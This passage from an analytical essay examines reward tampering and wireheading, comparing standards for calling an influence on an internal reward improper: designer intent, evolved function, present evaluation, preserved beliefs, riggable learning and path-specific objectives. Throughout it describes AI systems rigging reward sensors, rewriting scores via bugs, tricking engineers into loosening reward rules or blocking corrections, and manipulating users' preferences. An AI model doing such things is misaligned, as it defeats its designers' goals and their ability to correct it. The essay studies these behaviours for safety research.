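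Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some mappings from a detailed model to a simple one can't create an agent out of parts that don't adapt. A supposed decision in the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: the detailed parts that make it up all follow fixed rules, the mapping preserves every distinction in what the decision responds to, and every intervention on the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed model.

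A model needs to preserve the distinctions that the agent acts on. For example, a forager might follow a fixed rule of going left at dawn and right at dusk, while a simple model records only that the light is dim. If an experimenter makes dawns more common, the forager goes left more often in dim light. In the model, it appears to have adapted its rule, although only the mix of dawns and dusks has changed.

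### Is the choice of description arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the broadest claim. It argues that one can't say whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together form a reference frame:

- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies;
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions;
- what makes a goal meaningful, given that even a thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C;
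- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The paper illustrates the boundary problem with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, the stick may be part of what acts and perceives, or part of what the person acts on. With a neural network, the agent might likewise be the entire network together with its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on this choice.

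The paper calls these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves an exact definition of a reference frame and a formal proof for later work. It also suggests choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would be a reason to prefer some over others. In the actor-critic system, for example, two descriptions are compatible and experiments rule out a third.

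### Which differences matter for tampering?

Only some of these ambiguities affect whether an influence on reward counts as tampering. The table compares pairs of descriptions, using the forager where possible. It shows only whether the choice between them changes which influences on reward could be instrumental goals, not whether any of those influences is improper. The answers are inferences from the definitions and results above.

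| Competing descriptions | Can experiments separate them? | Could the choice change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is the gauge reading, or twice the reading plus 3 | No | No, the same plans are best |
| Reward is the gauge reading, or a constant | Only by which predicts more | Yes, with a constant the agent gains nothing from any influence |
| Reward is the gauge reading, or energy | Yes, if the reset works | Yes, the reset raises the reading but provides no food |
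| The forager seeks a high reading, or seeks a low one and always chooses badly | No | Yes, the reset raises reward in one case and lowers it in the other |
| An actor and a critic, or one agent that maximises reward | Yes, by interfering with the critic | Only if the agent's actions can interfere with the critic |
| The mouse wants any cheese, or only one kind | Yes, by changing the cheese | Not if tampering would affect both rewards in the same way |
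| The reset is part of the agent, or part of its surroundings | Not by experiment alone | Yes, if the model no longer treats pressing it as a decision |

Seemingly small differences between goals can matter a great deal. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to see something yellow behave alike until somebody offers them a block painted yellow, which gives only the second mouse what it wants.

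Choosing the model's level of detail is easier. If the agent's actions can alter part of its reward machinery, the model should include that part, even if a simpler model predicts ordinary behaviour equally well. A modeller can treat the actor and critic as one agent when studying how the forager finds food, but needs to separate them once the forager can eat the berry.

The possibility that the forager always chooses badly is more troublesome, because no experiment on its behaviour can rule it out. Anyone who says that the reset raises the forager's reward is therefore also assuming that the forager is reasonably good at pursuing its goals. Treating a reinforcement learning agent as a maximiser, as the standard account does, requires the same assumption, but in that case an engineer can check the sign of the reward in the code.

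## What makes an influence on an internal reward improper?

Suppose an engineer has checked the forager's wiring and confirmed that it maximises its gauge reading. Its best option is then to press the reset. Nothing in the causal graph makes this worse than eating, since both raise the same variable, so calling the reset tampering requires a standard from outside the graph.

### The sceptic's case

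There may be no such standard. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI whose reward depends only on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's makers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, then the same software is doing exactly what its makers want when it plays the same trick. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to somebody's goal.

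Nobody set a goal for a wild animal, so a sceptic can say that an animal that stimulates its own reward is just pursuing an odd goal. Gordon Seidoh Worley makes this argument about heroin in a comment on Armstrong's post. He writes that taking the drug feels from the inside like getting what one wants, and looks like wireheading only to someone who judges by another standard, such as evolution's. Armstrong mostly agrees, but replies that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin, and that he has himself done things he knew before, during and after that he didn't want to do.

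That reply weakens the sceptic's position, because it shows that people can fail to meet their own standards. Even if tampering is always relative to a goal, whether an action serves a given goal is a matter of fact. The sceptic also has to show that we have no better reason to judge by one goal than by any other.

### Two people and a drug

A hard case helps compare the candidates. Nina spends her evenings playing the violin, which she enjoys at 8 out of 10. She enjoys jigsaw puzzles at only 2. A drug would permanently change her enjoyment to 1 for the violin and 10 for jigsaws, and she would then do jigsaws every evening. Each jigsaw evening would be worth 6 points less than a violin evening by her present tastes, but 9 points more by her later ones.

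Tom spends his evenings drinking. His enjoyment of drinking is 8 and his enjoyment of running is 2. A drug would permanently change these to 1 and 10. The mathematics is the same as in Nina's case, but many people would call Tom's drug a treatment and hesitate to call Nina's one.

In a similar example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 at first and at +100 once they have persuaded him. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time, it shows him the theories whenever it has more than two steps to make up for the initial loss. The paper calls this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have. As with the stone crusher, the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems desirable, so it may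 not be enough to determine which reward function should count.

### What the designer intended

The published definition of tampering depends on the conditions that a designer or user intended. If someone built the forager to feed itself and installed the gauge for that purpose, pressing the reset is tampering. This standard is useful because it separates tampering from the user's own corrections.

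But the standard doesn't apply to Nina, because nobody designed her tastes. No user installed the rats' pleasure centre either, yet Everitt and colleagues count the electrodes as reward-function tampering and note that hedonic drugs can be seen the same way.

A defender could answer that people sometimes act as their own designers. Tom might decide what he wants to enjoy and ask a doctor to make the change. But then the standard is Tom's own view of the change.

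### What the reward was selected for

If an agent has no designer, its evolutionary history can determine what its reward is for. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes reward signals as motivating behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce. Drugs and electrodes fake these signals. If the forager's ancestors survived because their gauges tracked energy, then the gauge's purpose is to track energy, and the reset defeats that purpose. This standard depends on history rather than on anybody's wishes, so it applies to rats as well as robots.

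One objection to using evolution's aims as the standard is that people needn't share them. The essay's author, for example, doesn't care intrinsically about spreading his genes. The standard also makes junk food, video games and sex with contraception look like wireheading, and the essay says that many human values now look like it too.

One reply is that a malfunction need not be bad for anyone. A vasectomy, for example, stops part of the body from doing what it evolved to do, and the patient may be happy with the result. This reply preserves the standard, but "improper" then means only that a reward system isn't performing its evolved function.

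The standard is harder to apply to trained agents. Evolution selects foragers by whether they survive, which a false gauge reading can't help them do, but a training process may select them by the reading itself. If the reset works during training, the process will favour foragers that press it, and pressing it becomes part of what their reward system was selected for. An engineer who still calls pressing it improper is appealing to the intended reward again.

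Nina's drug passes unless playing the violin somehow helps her to survive or have children. Tom's drug arguably repairs a reward system that alcohol had distorted. So the standard can distinguish the two cases, but not always in a way that people would accept. A drug that made Nina want as many children as possible would also pass, even if the idea appals her now.

### What the agent thinks of it now

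Another standard, based on the idea behind current-reward-function optimisation, judges a change by the evaluation the agent has before making it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. This change scores perfectly under the new function but poorly under the old one, because the program will stop trying to win.

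This standard doesn't depend on a designer or an evolutionary history. It also explains why people might refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine. The essay on Reducing Suffering adapts the machine into a device that makes people believe that they, their families and the world are perfectly happy. Before entering, people can see that nobody would be looking after their children, even though they would believe all was well once inside.

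The gauge-maximising forager is a problem for this standard, because it approves of the reset under its present evaluation. The same point comes up in the comments on *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, where one commenter claims that an agent will reject tampering if it judges plans by its current values. Another replies that this depends on the values, since an agent might value tampering, for example as a way to keep its values from changing.

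The drug scores worse, 2 against 8, by both Nina's and Tom's present tastes, even if Tom asked for it himself. A natural response is to judge instead by idealised preferences, which the essay mentions. These are what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Tom's idealised preferences may well favour the drug, but someone has to decide how much knowledge and reflection to add, and different choices may give different answers.

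Always deferring to the present evaluation also risks lock-in. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at the start, even if he would have come to question them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count when a person's preferences change. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations it permits only inaction.

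### Keeping reward honest as evidence

The standards so far treat reward as something to maximise. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as evidence. In value reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know its true utility function u∗ and uses the rewards it receives to learn about it. The true utility of a state s is u∗(s), but the agent observes

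r = d_s(u∗(s)),

where d_s describes any distortion on the way. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, for instance, d_s turns every number into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability it gives to observing reward r in state s, taking any rigged sensors into account. C(u) is the probability it gives to u being its true utility function. From C one can calculate C(r | s), the probability that the true utility of s is r, by adding up the probabilities of all utility functions with u(s) = r. Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

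B(r | s) = C(r | s).

In other words, the agent must expect to observe each reward exactly as often as it expects that reward to be correct.

It follows that no permitted action shifts the agent's expected beliefs about its utility function. Let C(u | s, r) be the agent's belief in u after it observes r in state s. For every u,

C(u) = Σ_r B(r | s) C(u | s, r).

By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) equals C(u) times C(r | s, u), divided by C(r | s). Under the constraint, B(r | s) cancels the denominator, and the remaining probabilities sum to 1, leaving C(u). The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

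In the worked example, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to its being worth +1. A neutral outcome is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. It treats the report as proof that losing is good, so it values the plan at 1. The constraint forbids this plan because the program would be certain to observe a 1, yet it assigns only a 1/3 probability to that value being correct. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected value of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program chooses the neutral outcome.

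Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation in which agents could choose among four kinds of sensor, one honest and three distorted. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose the sensor that reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent could choose only the honest sensor under most settings.

This standard has the advantage of not requiring a list of actions that count as tampering, but it can let distortions through. If the chess program thought the two utility functions equally likely, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would satisfy the constraint, and the program would learn the opposite of the truth. The published results also cover only a single action followed by a single reward.

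The main difficulty for internal rewards is that the agent needs beliefs about some utility that its reward is evidence of. But the gauge-maximising forager is certain that a high reading is what matters, so the reset gives it a reward it considers correct, and the constraint allows the reset. Everitt and Hutter warn that some utility functions directly assign high utility to self-delusion.

The constraint can also be applied to Nina and Tom, though this goes beyond the published examples. Suppose each of them treats enjoyment as evidence of what is worth doing, and Nina thinks there is a 20% chance that evenings of jigsaws are worthwhile. Her drug fails the test because it would make her certain to enjoy them, and so certain to receive evidence that she considers only 20% likely to be correct. Tom is already certain that running is worthwhile, and his drug passes because it would make his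 enjoyment agree with his beliefs. By this test, his present lack of enjoyment is the distortion. But if Nina thinks an evening is worthwhile simply because she enjoys it, her drug passes too.

### Choosing which reward to learn

An agent may also tamper by steering the process that determines its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. A banker's rewards are easier to get, so the child would receive 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's.

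If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable. In an unriggable process, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | π) E[R | h] does not depend on π.

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. The same must hold from any point partway through the history.

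Uninfluenceable learning is stricter, because the reward function must depend only on facts about the environment. If the parents always agree, the child only discovers a fact by asking, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently gives either answer with probability one half, the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines its goal when the parents would disagree.

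That gap allows manipulation. For example, a program will play white or black in a game of chess, depending on a coin toss, and is supposed to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for white's victory is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that unriggable learning corresponds to an action having no average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceable learning to an action having no effect in any individual case.

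The best argument for this standard is that rigging can be bad for an agent by every goal it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whatever the child becomes. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been worth more by both reward functions: 10 instead of 9 by the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld version of the example. One agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" learned not to ask, so that it could stay undecided and take the banker's money.

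But rigging in this sense is common in ordinary life. Nina's violin lessons determined what she would enjoy, just as her drug does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. A brain whose rewards change with experience seems likely to be riggable too.

Perhaps the lessons revealed that Nina was already the sort of person who would love the violin, in which case they resemble asking parents who agree. A drug that makes anyone love jigsaws reveals nothing about her. In both of the formal accounts that Armstrong compares, a process is uninfluenceable only if something the agent can't alter, such as the user's true wishes, settles what its reward function should be. For Nina, that would have to be a fact about her own nature, and it is far from clear that there is one, because practice may create a taste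 as much as reveal it.

### Manipulating a narrow measurement

Later in 2019, Stuart Armstrong tried to derive a definition from examples. In *Defining AI wireheading*, an AI is tasked with raising atmospheric pressure. It is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, takes control of the world's barometers or builds a small pressurised dome around each of them. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible, but it would not be wireheading, because it would actually raise the pressure.

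Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure progress towards some goal, instead of moving towards that goal, and the channel no longer measures that progress afterwards. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. Unlike definitions tied to a particular causal diagram, this one doesn't specify in advance which part of the system is the channel. The forager's gauge is small compared with the body whose energy it measures, so resetting it fits the definition well if the goal is to be fed.

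The boundary between proper and improper influence is vague. If the domes around the barometers grow and merge, they eventually enclose the whole planet, and the AI is then doing its job. One commenter replies that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes, so borderline cases may rarely arise. The requirement that the channel be *intended* to measure something is a more serious problem for undesigned agents. Replacing "intended" with "selected" brings back the difficulties with evolved functions.

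If enjoyment is a narrow channel that measures how well Nina's life is going, the drug manipulates the channel without improving her life. But if enjoyment is part of what makes her life go well, the drug also affects how well her life goes. The definition takes the goal as given, so it doesn't determine which view is right.

### Which standards fit on a causal graph?

Only one of these standards can be stated using just the arrows of a causal graph. Under that standard, a learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends on the environment and no directed path leads from the agent's policy to the reward function. Most of the others can be written as conditions on a causal model by adding probabilities, functions or labels. The conditions for the designer's intentions, preserved beliefs and learning come from the published work, while those for evolved function and present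 evaluation are inferences from the arguments above.

| Standard | Condition for an action to be proper | What someone must add to the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intentions | It stays within a permitted set of state-action pairs | The permitted set |
| Evolved or trained function | The reward still responds to the variable it was selected to track | That variable, from the history of selection |
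| Present evaluation | By the current settings Θ_t, the expected outcome is at least as good as without the action | The settings, and which of the agent's evaluations they represent |
| Preserved beliefs | B(r \| s) = C(r \| s) in every state it may lead to | The agent's beliefs about its utility function |
| Unriggable learning | The expected reward function is the same under every policy | The probabilities |
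| Uninfluenceable learning | No directed path leads from policy to reward function | Only the label on the reward function |
| Narrow measurement | No exact condition | The goal, and a limit on what counts as narrow |

The sceptic is right about at least one imaginable agent. Suppose the gauge-maximising forager came together by chance, with no designer and no history of selection, and has only ever wanted a high reading. The reset is good by the forager's present evaluation, and it changes neither the forager's beliefs about what matters nor its later reward function. We then have no grounds under any of these standards to call the reset improper. Real animals have evolved, and people often have conflicting views about what they want, so in their case we have at least something to appeal to.

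## Which causal paths to an internal reward count as tampering?

An animal can raise its reward by eating a meal, tasting a sweetener or stimulating its brain with an electrode. If the animal has an evolutionary history or views of its own, these give us some standard for comparing the actions. Whether an action counts as tampering may then depend on its causal path to the reward.

### Seven routes

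Majha and colleagues use arrows to show how an agent could wirehead through its reward, observations or beliefs, or through the function that produces each of them. Everitt and colleagues also consider a route through the feedback that trains the reward function. The table groups these routes by what they affect, and adds the ordinary route through the world and the link from reward to learning. This grouping is an inference, since no published list seems to divide the routes in quite this way.

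| Route | Path in words | Biological example | Artificial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events | The action changes the world, and the reward responds | A rat finds food and eats it | A gridworld agent delivers a diamond |
| Senses | The action changes what the senses report, without the event they normally report | Someone drinks artificially sweetened lemonade | A car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver |
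| Internal states | The action changes a need or belief that the reward depends on | Someone takes a pill that suppresses hunger | A program sets its own needs to zero |
| Parameters | The action changes how the reward weighs those states | Someone learns to like coffee | A gridworld agent flips the rock parameter |
| Output | The action sets the reward signal itself | A rat stimulates its pleasure centre through an electrode | A program uses a bug in a game to rewrite its score |
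| Updating process | The action influences whoever or whatever adjusts the parameters | A child chooses which parent to ask about careers | A program designs its own update and installs it in place of the manufacturer's |
| Use of the reward | The action changes how reward affects learning or choice | Someone takes an imaginary drug that stops pleasures from forming habits | A program switches off its own learning |

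Everitt and colleagues report that some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to maximise its score directly.

The program that sets its needs to zero comes from Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The agent moves through a small simulated building and has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its reward at each step is the drop in drive:

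r_t = D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1}).

In some runs, Metoyer gives the agent an extra action that sets all three needs to 0. Every need starts at 0.5, so the initial drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that uses the extra action immediately therefore earns 0.75 without seeing, picking up or opening anything. Metoyer classifies this as tampering with the reward function's input, because the function itself works as before.

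Metoyer counts farming as reward hacking, not tampering. In farming, the agent drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up relieves a need. This uses the causal path through world events, so an agent can take that path and still defeat the purpose of its reward.

### Where the routes merge

In the forager's graph, the arrow D → G represents every way that pressing the reset button could raise the gauge without food. The button might jam a sensor, overwrite a stored energy level, change the gauge's rule or force its output to 1. Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that whether a path is direct depends on the model. If a modeller adds the sensor as a node, part of the direct arrow becomes a path through the sensor, so a more detailed model can separate these routes.

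When other states make up the reward, no amount of detail will separate the output route from the route through internal states. For the creature whose reward W is just its energy plus its warmth, the two routes are the same. The parameter route is also hard to separate from the last route in the table, because if no part of the creature calculates W, giving warmth more weight can only mean changing how the creature learns or chooses.

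Metoyer's drive likewise consists of the agent's needs, so the agent can't lower its drive without changing its needs. But those needs are only numbers that are meant to track what the agent has done, and they can be wrong. A starving animal's lack of glucose, by contrast, is an actual shortage. If a vet injects glucose into its blood, the treatment bypasses the mouth and stomach and acts on an internal state, but the animal really does have more energy afterwards. Whether changing an internal state makes the reward misleading therefore depends on whether that state is a record of something else or is itself what the reward is about.

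### Verdicts for a robot

The standards of impropriety can be applied definitively only to a specified agent. Suppose an engineer who wants a robotic forager that keeps itself fed tries many versions and keeps the ones that succeed. The robot judges plans by applying its current gauge rule to the energy it predicts. It also treats gauge readings as evidence of how well it is doing, which it believes depends on its energy. Every action in the table except finding food makes the robot miss a meal.

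| Route and action | Designer's intentions | Function it was selected for | Present evaluation | Preserved beliefs | Uninfluenceable learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World events: finds food | Proper, this is the task | Proper, the gauge follows energy | Proper, energy rises | Proper, the reading is correct | Proper, the gauge rule stays the same |
| Senses: jams its energy sensor | Improper, the engineer relied on the sensor | Improper, the sensor stops following energy | Improper, it misses a meal | Improper, it expects a false reading | Proper, only the rule's input changes |
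| Internal states: overwrites its stored energy level | Improper, the engineer relied on the record | Improper, the record stops following energy | Improper, it misses a meal | Improper, it expects a false reading | Proper, only the rule's input changes |
| Parameters: makes the rule score empty as full | Improper, only the engineer may edit the rule | Improper, a high reading no longer means energy | Improper, the old rule scores hunger at 0 | Improper, it expects a false reading | Improper, its choice changes the rule |
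| Output: forces the reading to 1 | Improper, the reading should come from the rule | Improper, the reading ignores energy | Improper, it misses a meal | Improper, it expects a false reading | Unclear, the override may or may not count as part of the rule |
| Updating process: tricks the engineer into loosening the rule | Improper, the engineer expected honest reports | Improper, the new rule follows energy less well | Improper, it misses a meal | Improper, it expects inflated readings | Improper, its choice determines the update |
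| Use of the reward: switches off its learning | Improper if the engineer wanted it to keep learning | Proper, the gauge still follows energy | Unclear, it misses a meal but may protect its liking for food | Proper, the readings stay correct | Proper, the gauge rule stays the same |

These verdicts are inferences from each standard's conditions. The table omits unriggable learning, because its verdicts depend on how likely each update is. It also omits narrow measurement, which gives much the same verdicts as selected function if selection produced the channel.

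Uninfluenceable learning protects only the reward function, so the robot can still jam its sensor. An engineer who relied on it would need another safeguard for the function's inputs. Switching off learning passes most of the tests because the gauge remains accurate, even though the robot can no longer learn from it.

### Sweeteners, painkillers, beliefs and tastes

Whether a path counts as tampering is less clear for people, who have no designer and often hold several views about what they want. The literature on tampering barely covers the following cases, so the verdicts on them again rest on argument.

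Artificial sweetener in a drink reaches the reward through the senses. The tongue reacts much as it would to sugar, but the drink supplies little or no energy. If sweetness evolved to track energy, the sweetener is improper by the standard of evolved function. The tongue still works and will detect sugar in the next meal, so the sweetener resembles a picture of a diamond in front of a working camera. It is proper by present evaluation for somebody who wants a sweet taste without the calories. Whether it passes the test of preserved beliefs depends on what the drinker takes sweetness to be evidence of. If she takes it as evidence of energy, the drink fails, because she expects a taste that she knows is misleading. If she takes it only as evidence that the drink is pleasant, the drink passes.

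Two uses of a painkiller can affect pain through the same causal path, yet only one may count as tampering. A dentist numbs a patient's jaw before drilling, and a runner numbs a broken ankle to finish a race. Both injections block nerves, so pain stops tracking damage. The patient loses little, because the dentist is already treating the tooth, but the runner loses the warning that would have made her stop. Both injections are improper by the standard of evolved function, and both may be proper by present evaluation if the runner cares more about the race than about her ankle. Her idealised preferences are more likely to distinguish the two, because with more time to think she might want to be able to walk next month. Opioids can produce pleasure as well as dull pain, so a single pill can affect reward through two paths.

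People can also change their beliefs to feel better. Suppose a man has found a lump and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is harmless. He will feel relieved if he comes to believe that it is harmless, and he treats relief as a sign that he is well. If he sees a doctor who can tell for certain, he has a 70% chance of relief. Everitt and Hutter's constraint permits this because the chance of relief matches his belief. It forbids him from talking himself into believing that the lump is harmless, because he would then be certain to feel relieved while his current belief gives only a 70% chance that he is well.

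A predictable change of feeling need not suggest tampering. A woman who knows that flying is safe may still be terrified of it, and therapy that reliably calms her brings her fear into line with what she already believes. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether updating beliefs by Bayes' rule prevents an agent from manipulating them, though they suggest it might seem to. Their cleaning robot can get round the rule by overwriting a belief after calculating it correctly.

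Acquiring a taste changes the reward's parameters. Most people dislike their first coffee, and bitterness probably evolved as a warning of poison. Learning to enjoy coffee weakens that warning, so it looks improper by the standard of evolved function. But humans also evolved the ability to adjust their tastes after eating something without getting ill. If we judge by the function of the system that learns tastes, learning to like coffee is what that system was selected to do. The standard doesn't settle which system's function to use. Uninfluenceable learning gives a definite answer, but an implausible one, because it rules out acquiring any taste by choosing what to drink.

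### Dividing an effect between paths

An action can affect a reward along several causal paths, and only some of them may be objectionable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex might affect their qualifications, which affect whether they get the job. The legal question is whether sex also influences the hiring decision directly.

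Pearl defines a path-specific effect as the effect on an outcome Y of switching from a reference action x* to another action x, along chosen arrows only. In a modified model, the chosen arrows transmit what happens under x, and all the other arrows transmit what would have happened under x*. The path-specific effect is the value of Y in this model minus its value under x*.

Suppose the forager's reference action is *left* and its new action is *reset*. The gauge has two inputs, the decision and the energy that results from it, and each can take the value it would have after either action.

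| Decision that reaches the gauge directly | Energy is what it would be after | Expected gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.8 |
| Left | Reset | 0 |
| Reset | Left | 1 |
| Reset | Reset | 1 |

The total effect of switching from left to reset is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. To isolate the path through energy, we let energy respond to the reset while the gauge behaves as if the forager had gone left. The gauge then copies an energy of 0, so this path contributes 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If we next let the reset reach the gauge directly, the reading rises from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. The two contributions add up to the total:

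−0.8 + 1 = +0.2.

Each contribution depends on the order of the changes. If the direct arrow changes first, the reading rises from 0.8 to 1, a contribution of +0.2. Changing the energy afterwards contributes nothing, because the reset has already overwritten the gauge. Both divisions are correct, but adding the −0.8 from one to the +0.2 from the other would give −0.6 rather than the total effect of +0.2. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect of the switch minus the direct effect of switching back. Here, switching back from reset to left has a direct effect of −1, so the total is −0.8 − (−1) = +0.2.

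Weinberger calls the +0.2 the sufficient direct effect and the +1 the necessary direct effect. The sufficient effect is how much the reset would add to the gauge if the forager's energy were kept at the level it would have after going left. The necessary effect is how much the gauge would fall if the forager stayed as hungry as the reset leaves it but the reset no longer directly affected the gauge.

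The necessary effect seems more useful for detecting tampering, although neither author suggests this. It compares the reading with what an undisturbed gauge would show for the forager's actual energy, so it measures how wrong the reading is. A forager that presses the reset gains only 0.2 over going left, but its gauge overstates its energy by 1.

The contributions depend on the order of the changes because the reset overwrites the gauge. If the reset instead added 1 to the reading, the direct arrow would contribute +1 and the energy path −0.8 in either order.

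### Rewarding only some of the paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses path-specific effects to design agents. It divides the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and an agent could easily harm it on purpose. The paper's examples include a user's political beliefs and the physical machinery that implements a reward function.

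An agent with a path-specific objective scores each action a by the reward it would bring if S responded to a but Z took the values it would have had under a baseline action ā. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of

U_{a, Z_ā}.

The model that the agent optimises has no directed path from the agent's action to Z, so by the path rule the agent has no instrumental goal to influence Z.

Suppose the forager's objective counts only the path D → E → G, and the baseline is going left. The direct arrow D → G then always carries the value "left", so the gauge copies energy whatever the forager does. Left scores 0.8, right 0.2 and reset 0, so the forager goes for the food. It still maximises a gauge reading, but one calculated as if the reset had no direct effect on the gauge.

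The baseline matters as much as the choice of paths. If the baseline action is "right", the scores stay the same, because the gauge copies energy after "right" too. If it is "reset", the direct arrow always transmits "reset", so all three actions score 1 and the forager has no reason to eat. The designer therefore has to know at least one action that leaves the gauge alone, which is easier than listing every action that interferes with it.

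Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long route, unless the person has already fallen in for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one.

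That flexibility could be a problem for an internal reward. If the forager's objective holds the gauge at its current settings and an accident jams the gauge at 1, every action scores 1. The forager will then stop looking for food, even though it didn't cause the fault.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the baseline. The designer can simulate what a trusted policy would have done to the delicate state, assume a rule for how that state normally changes, or keep it at its present value. They point out that several earlier proposals are special cases. For instance, current-reward-function optimisation keeps the reward function at its present value, and the counterfactual design simulates a safe policy. With any of these methods, the baseline value must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the delicate state.

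The designer also has to work out the effects along the permitted paths. Experiments alone generally can't reveal them over more than one time step, although a simulator can. The problem occurs when one variable carries the action's influence along both a permitted path and one that isn't permitted. For example, being well fed may help a forager find more food the next day and also make its gauge less sensitive. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives graphical conditions under which controlled experiments are enough to determine these effects.

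Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. An appetite may not be stable, since eating sweet food for its energy can still change how much sugar a person wants.

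*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the path rule holds for intended outcomes too. An agent with a path-specific objective may therefore change its reward machinery without intending to.

For an animal, the hardest requirement is drawing the boundary between permitted and forbidden paths. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide real settings into variables, and that deciding which states are delicate is an ethical question. If other states make up the reward, there may also be no arrow to exclude. An objective for the creature with reward W could ignore the creature's warmth, but that would leave out part of the reward rather than exclude an improper route to it.

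### A definition without a marked reward

The following definition combines these ideas and does not appear in any of the published work. It keeps Everitt and colleagues' concern with broken relationships, uses the comparison with a baseline found in path-specific effects, and relies on experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues to locate the reward.

An observer first has to specify four things:

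1. a causal model that includes every part of the reward machinery that the agent's actions can affect;
2. an internal reward R, located by intervening on the agent and watching how it learns or plans;
3. a target T, the condition that R is supposed to track, and the standard that selects it, such as evolved function or the agent's idealised preferences;
4. a baseline action b.

An action a tampers with R, relative to T and b, if it meets two conditions:

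- compared with b, it changes R, or the way R depends on other variables, along at least one path that doesn't pass through T;
- as a result, R tracks T less accurately than it would have after b.

Under the second condition, R tracks T accurately if R changes as the standard requires when someone intervenes to change T and leaves the rest of the machinery alone.

Suppose the forager's target is energy and the baseline is going left. Resetting the gauge changes its reading by a path that bypasses energy. After going left, if someone changed the forager's energy from 0 to 1, the gauge's reading would change too. After a reset, the gauge reads 1 at either energy level, so the reset is tampering. Going right usually yields less food, but it isn't tampering because it affects the gauge only through energy. Repairing a faulty gauge also bypasses energy, but it makes the gauge more accurate, so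 it doesn't meet the second condition for tampering.

The definition also covers an agent that stops an engineer from correcting its gauge, as long as the baseline is to allow the correction.

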